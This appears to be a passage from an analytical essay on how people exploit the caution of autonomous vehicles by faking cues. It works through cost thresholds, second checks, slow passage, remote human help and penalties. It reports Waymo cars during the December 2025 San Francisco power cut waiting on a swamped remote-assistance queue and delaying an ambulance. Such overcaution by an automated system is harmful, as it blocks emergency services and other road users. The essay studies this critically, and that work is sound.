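As the model predicts, people became more likely to have yielded as they approached the collision point. The best fit implied that they considered a collision only as bad as losing three seconds, although the researchers had programmed the vehicle to treat it as equal to losing 100 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that participants trusted the operator to stop the vehicle, or that they were avoiding discomfort rather than injury. In the last metre, nearly everyone who was still in a contest gave way, whereas the model predicts that only about half would.

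Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contests, but this figure is a poor guide to real streets because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and farther away after a loss, to produce as many close contests as possible. The study also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it doesn't show that playing chicken reduces exploitation.

The operator had to make three emergency stops in 540 crossings. Each time, the participant admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Such cases were rare, but these participants did what critics of predictable yielding expect people to do, which is to find the part of the system that will always give way and take advantage of it.

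### A second check

A designer who rejects threats can still make fakes less effective. Suppose the system in the invented example runs a second check whenever it detects the cue, and withholds only if the check confirms the cue. The check confirms 95 per cent of genuine cues and 10 per cent of false ones, whether faked or accidental. With half the unprotected cases faked, about 90 genuine cues and 45 false ones pass the check, so *p* rises from 0.17 to about 0.67. The system can then safely go back to withholding even when *H* is only three times *M*, and in that case its total loss falls from 300*M* to about 75*M*.

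The check also rejects about five genuine cues. This is acceptable when fakes are common, because only about 1 per cent of the rejected cues are genuine. But if nobody is faking, the check rejects about 13 cues, and 37 per cent of them are genuine. That share is above both thresholds, so the system should ignore the second check and withhold for those cues as well, because following the check could endanger people.

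The two cues also have to be independent, so that an attacker who fakes one doesn't automatically fake the other. A second camera would see the same cone and confirm it. A record of planned roadworks would be a better check, because a prankster with a cone can't easily add an entry to it. But emergency crews put out cones without notice, so a car that drove past every unrecorded cone would eventually endanger someone. Checks on red-cross emblems have the same weakness.

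### Slowing down instead of stopping

A vehicle usually has more options than the two in the basic calculation. It can pass slowly, change its route, pull over, or stop where it is. These graded responses make being fooled less serious, and the system can use them without deciding whether the cue is genuine.

Suppose *H* = 10*M* and the vehicle can pass a suspicious cue at walking pace. In this invented case, passing slowly costs 0.5*M* if the cue is genuine, because some danger remains, and 0.1*M* if it is false. At *p* = 0.17, the expected costs are:

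| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Continue at normal speed | 1.73*M* |
| Stop | 0.83*M* |
| Pass slowly | 0.17*M* |

Passing slowly is the best choice when *p* is between about 1 and 64 per cent. Without any faking, *p* would be 91 per cent and the car should stop. Passing slowly is therefore most useful when faking has made the cue unreliable.

Letting a vehicle pass slowly instead of stopping depends on slow passage being much safer. It plausibly is when two boxes sit beside a lane, because a car at walking pace can stop almost at once if someone steps out, but not at a closed bridge, where driving slowly only delays the fall. A missile has fewer intermediate options than a car, although a drone might be able to circle while a person looks again.

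Creeping forward is a graded response to people in the way. A car that edges out at a junction signals that it is about to move, and polite or inattentive people may then make room. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so at 3 km/h the car has only 1 per cent of the energy it has at 30 km/h, but it can still crush a foot or knock over a frail person. If the car always stops short of contact, a determined person can learn to stand still. Creeping also doesn't help against a parked car or a ring of cones.

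Where the vehicle stops also matters. A car that pulls over interrupts its own trip but lets other traffic pass, while one that stops in the lane also holds up everyone behind it. The vehicle should stop in the lane only when it can't reach the kerb safely.

### Asking a person for help

A person who looks at the camera images may recognise at once that a cone is a prank. In *Advice, not control*, Waymo (2026) explains that its remote agents don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a question when it needs help, and its software decides whether to follow the answer. The one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from those abroad, so the wait for a free agent matters more.

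In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), about half were in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the US could move a stopped vehicle.

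Human advice can be wrong, and the car may follow it. Companies told a Senate inquiry that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. A remote agent sees the street through the same cameras as the software, so a convincing fake may deceive both. Human review therefore makes it less disruptive for a car to hold back, but at some risk of causing it to act when it shouldn't.

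It also has a limited capacity, so a small increase in demand can turn a short delay into a long one. Suppose the agents can answer 30 requests a minute. At 25 a minute, most cars get help quickly, but at 35, the queue grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. The dark lights triggered the same cautious rule across a large part of Waymo's fleet, even though nobody was attacking it.

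Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so they can cross without help. Sometimes, though, a car waits for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo (2025) says it introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

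Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles operated in the affected area and recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic and other drivers, and therefore overstates the number caused by dark signals.

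*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how the delays affected other people. Staff identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of those calls lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

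The loss from a needless stop therefore depends on how many other cars are stopped. One car waiting at a quiet junction delays its passenger, but when hundreds are waiting, the next one may block an ambulance. If *H* stays at ten times the original *M* and congestion multiplies *M* by five, the threshold for withholding rises from 9 to 33 per cent. A car that considers only its own junction will miss this. Robotaxis also blocked one another. A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, suggests that operators may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat every vehicle separately.

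Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The software did what Waymo had designed it to do, but the design was part of the problem because it let hundreds of cars depend on the same small group of people at once. Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as having a power cut so that cars there need to ask less often.

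The regional marker works like a second cue. A single dark light might be a perception error, but if every light in the district is dark, a power cut is the obvious explanation. This remedy is specific to power cuts, though, and an earthquake or a large fire could produce many questions of a different kind. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. It also says that the hotline had failed before, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response.

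At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had trained more hotline staff and created a system to handle the most urgent problems first. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo hadn't paused the service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

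An attacker would find it hard to cause so many requests at once with cones, and cutting off a city's electricity is far harder. But on an evening when demand was already high, a few dozen coordinated fakes could push the agents' queue past its limit. Spare capacity protects against this, as does a rule that sends cars to the kerb when answers are slow.

More decisive cars bring back the risk of driving on when they should hold back. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* describes a car that tried to pass police vehicles as they slowed motorway traffic so that officers could clear debris. Officers had to block its path. Nothing links this incident to the changes Waymo made after the power cut, but it shows why a company can't solve over-caution just by programming its cars to wait less.

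### Penalties and records

Punishing people who fake a cue reduces the number of fakes without making the system less cautious. If a faker gains *G* and faces a penalty *F* with probability *d*, faking stops being worthwhile when *dF* is greater than *G*. If the chance of punishment is 1 per cent, deterring a prank worth $20 to the prankster requires a penalty of more than $2,000.

Cameras on a robotaxi make it easier to identify someone who exploits its caution, but that person may still go unpunished. Denver prosecutors at first declined to charge the man who had trapped Waymo's cars, which left *d* at zero. In war, a trial may be unlikely, and exploiting a cautious rule may save a soldier's life. Penalties also have to spare people who trigger a rule by accident, such as someone who parks a bicycle where it confuses a planner.

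Game theory can make penalties look more certain than they are. When *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) changed the payoffs in a model of cyclists and autonomous vehicles, the cyclists yielded and the vehicles went ahead. This shows that the right incentives would work on cyclists who behave like those in the model, but not that a city could create those incentives.

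Records are useful even if nobody is punished, because the threshold depends on *p*, and *p* changes when people start faking. A system that always withholds gets no feedback on whether it was right, so someone has to investigate afterwards. The operator can check a random sample rather than every case. In the invented example, a sample of 100 detected cues would contain about 17 genuine ones, and the estimate of *p* would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true value, which is only just precise enough to show that *p* has fallen below a threshold of 25 per cent.
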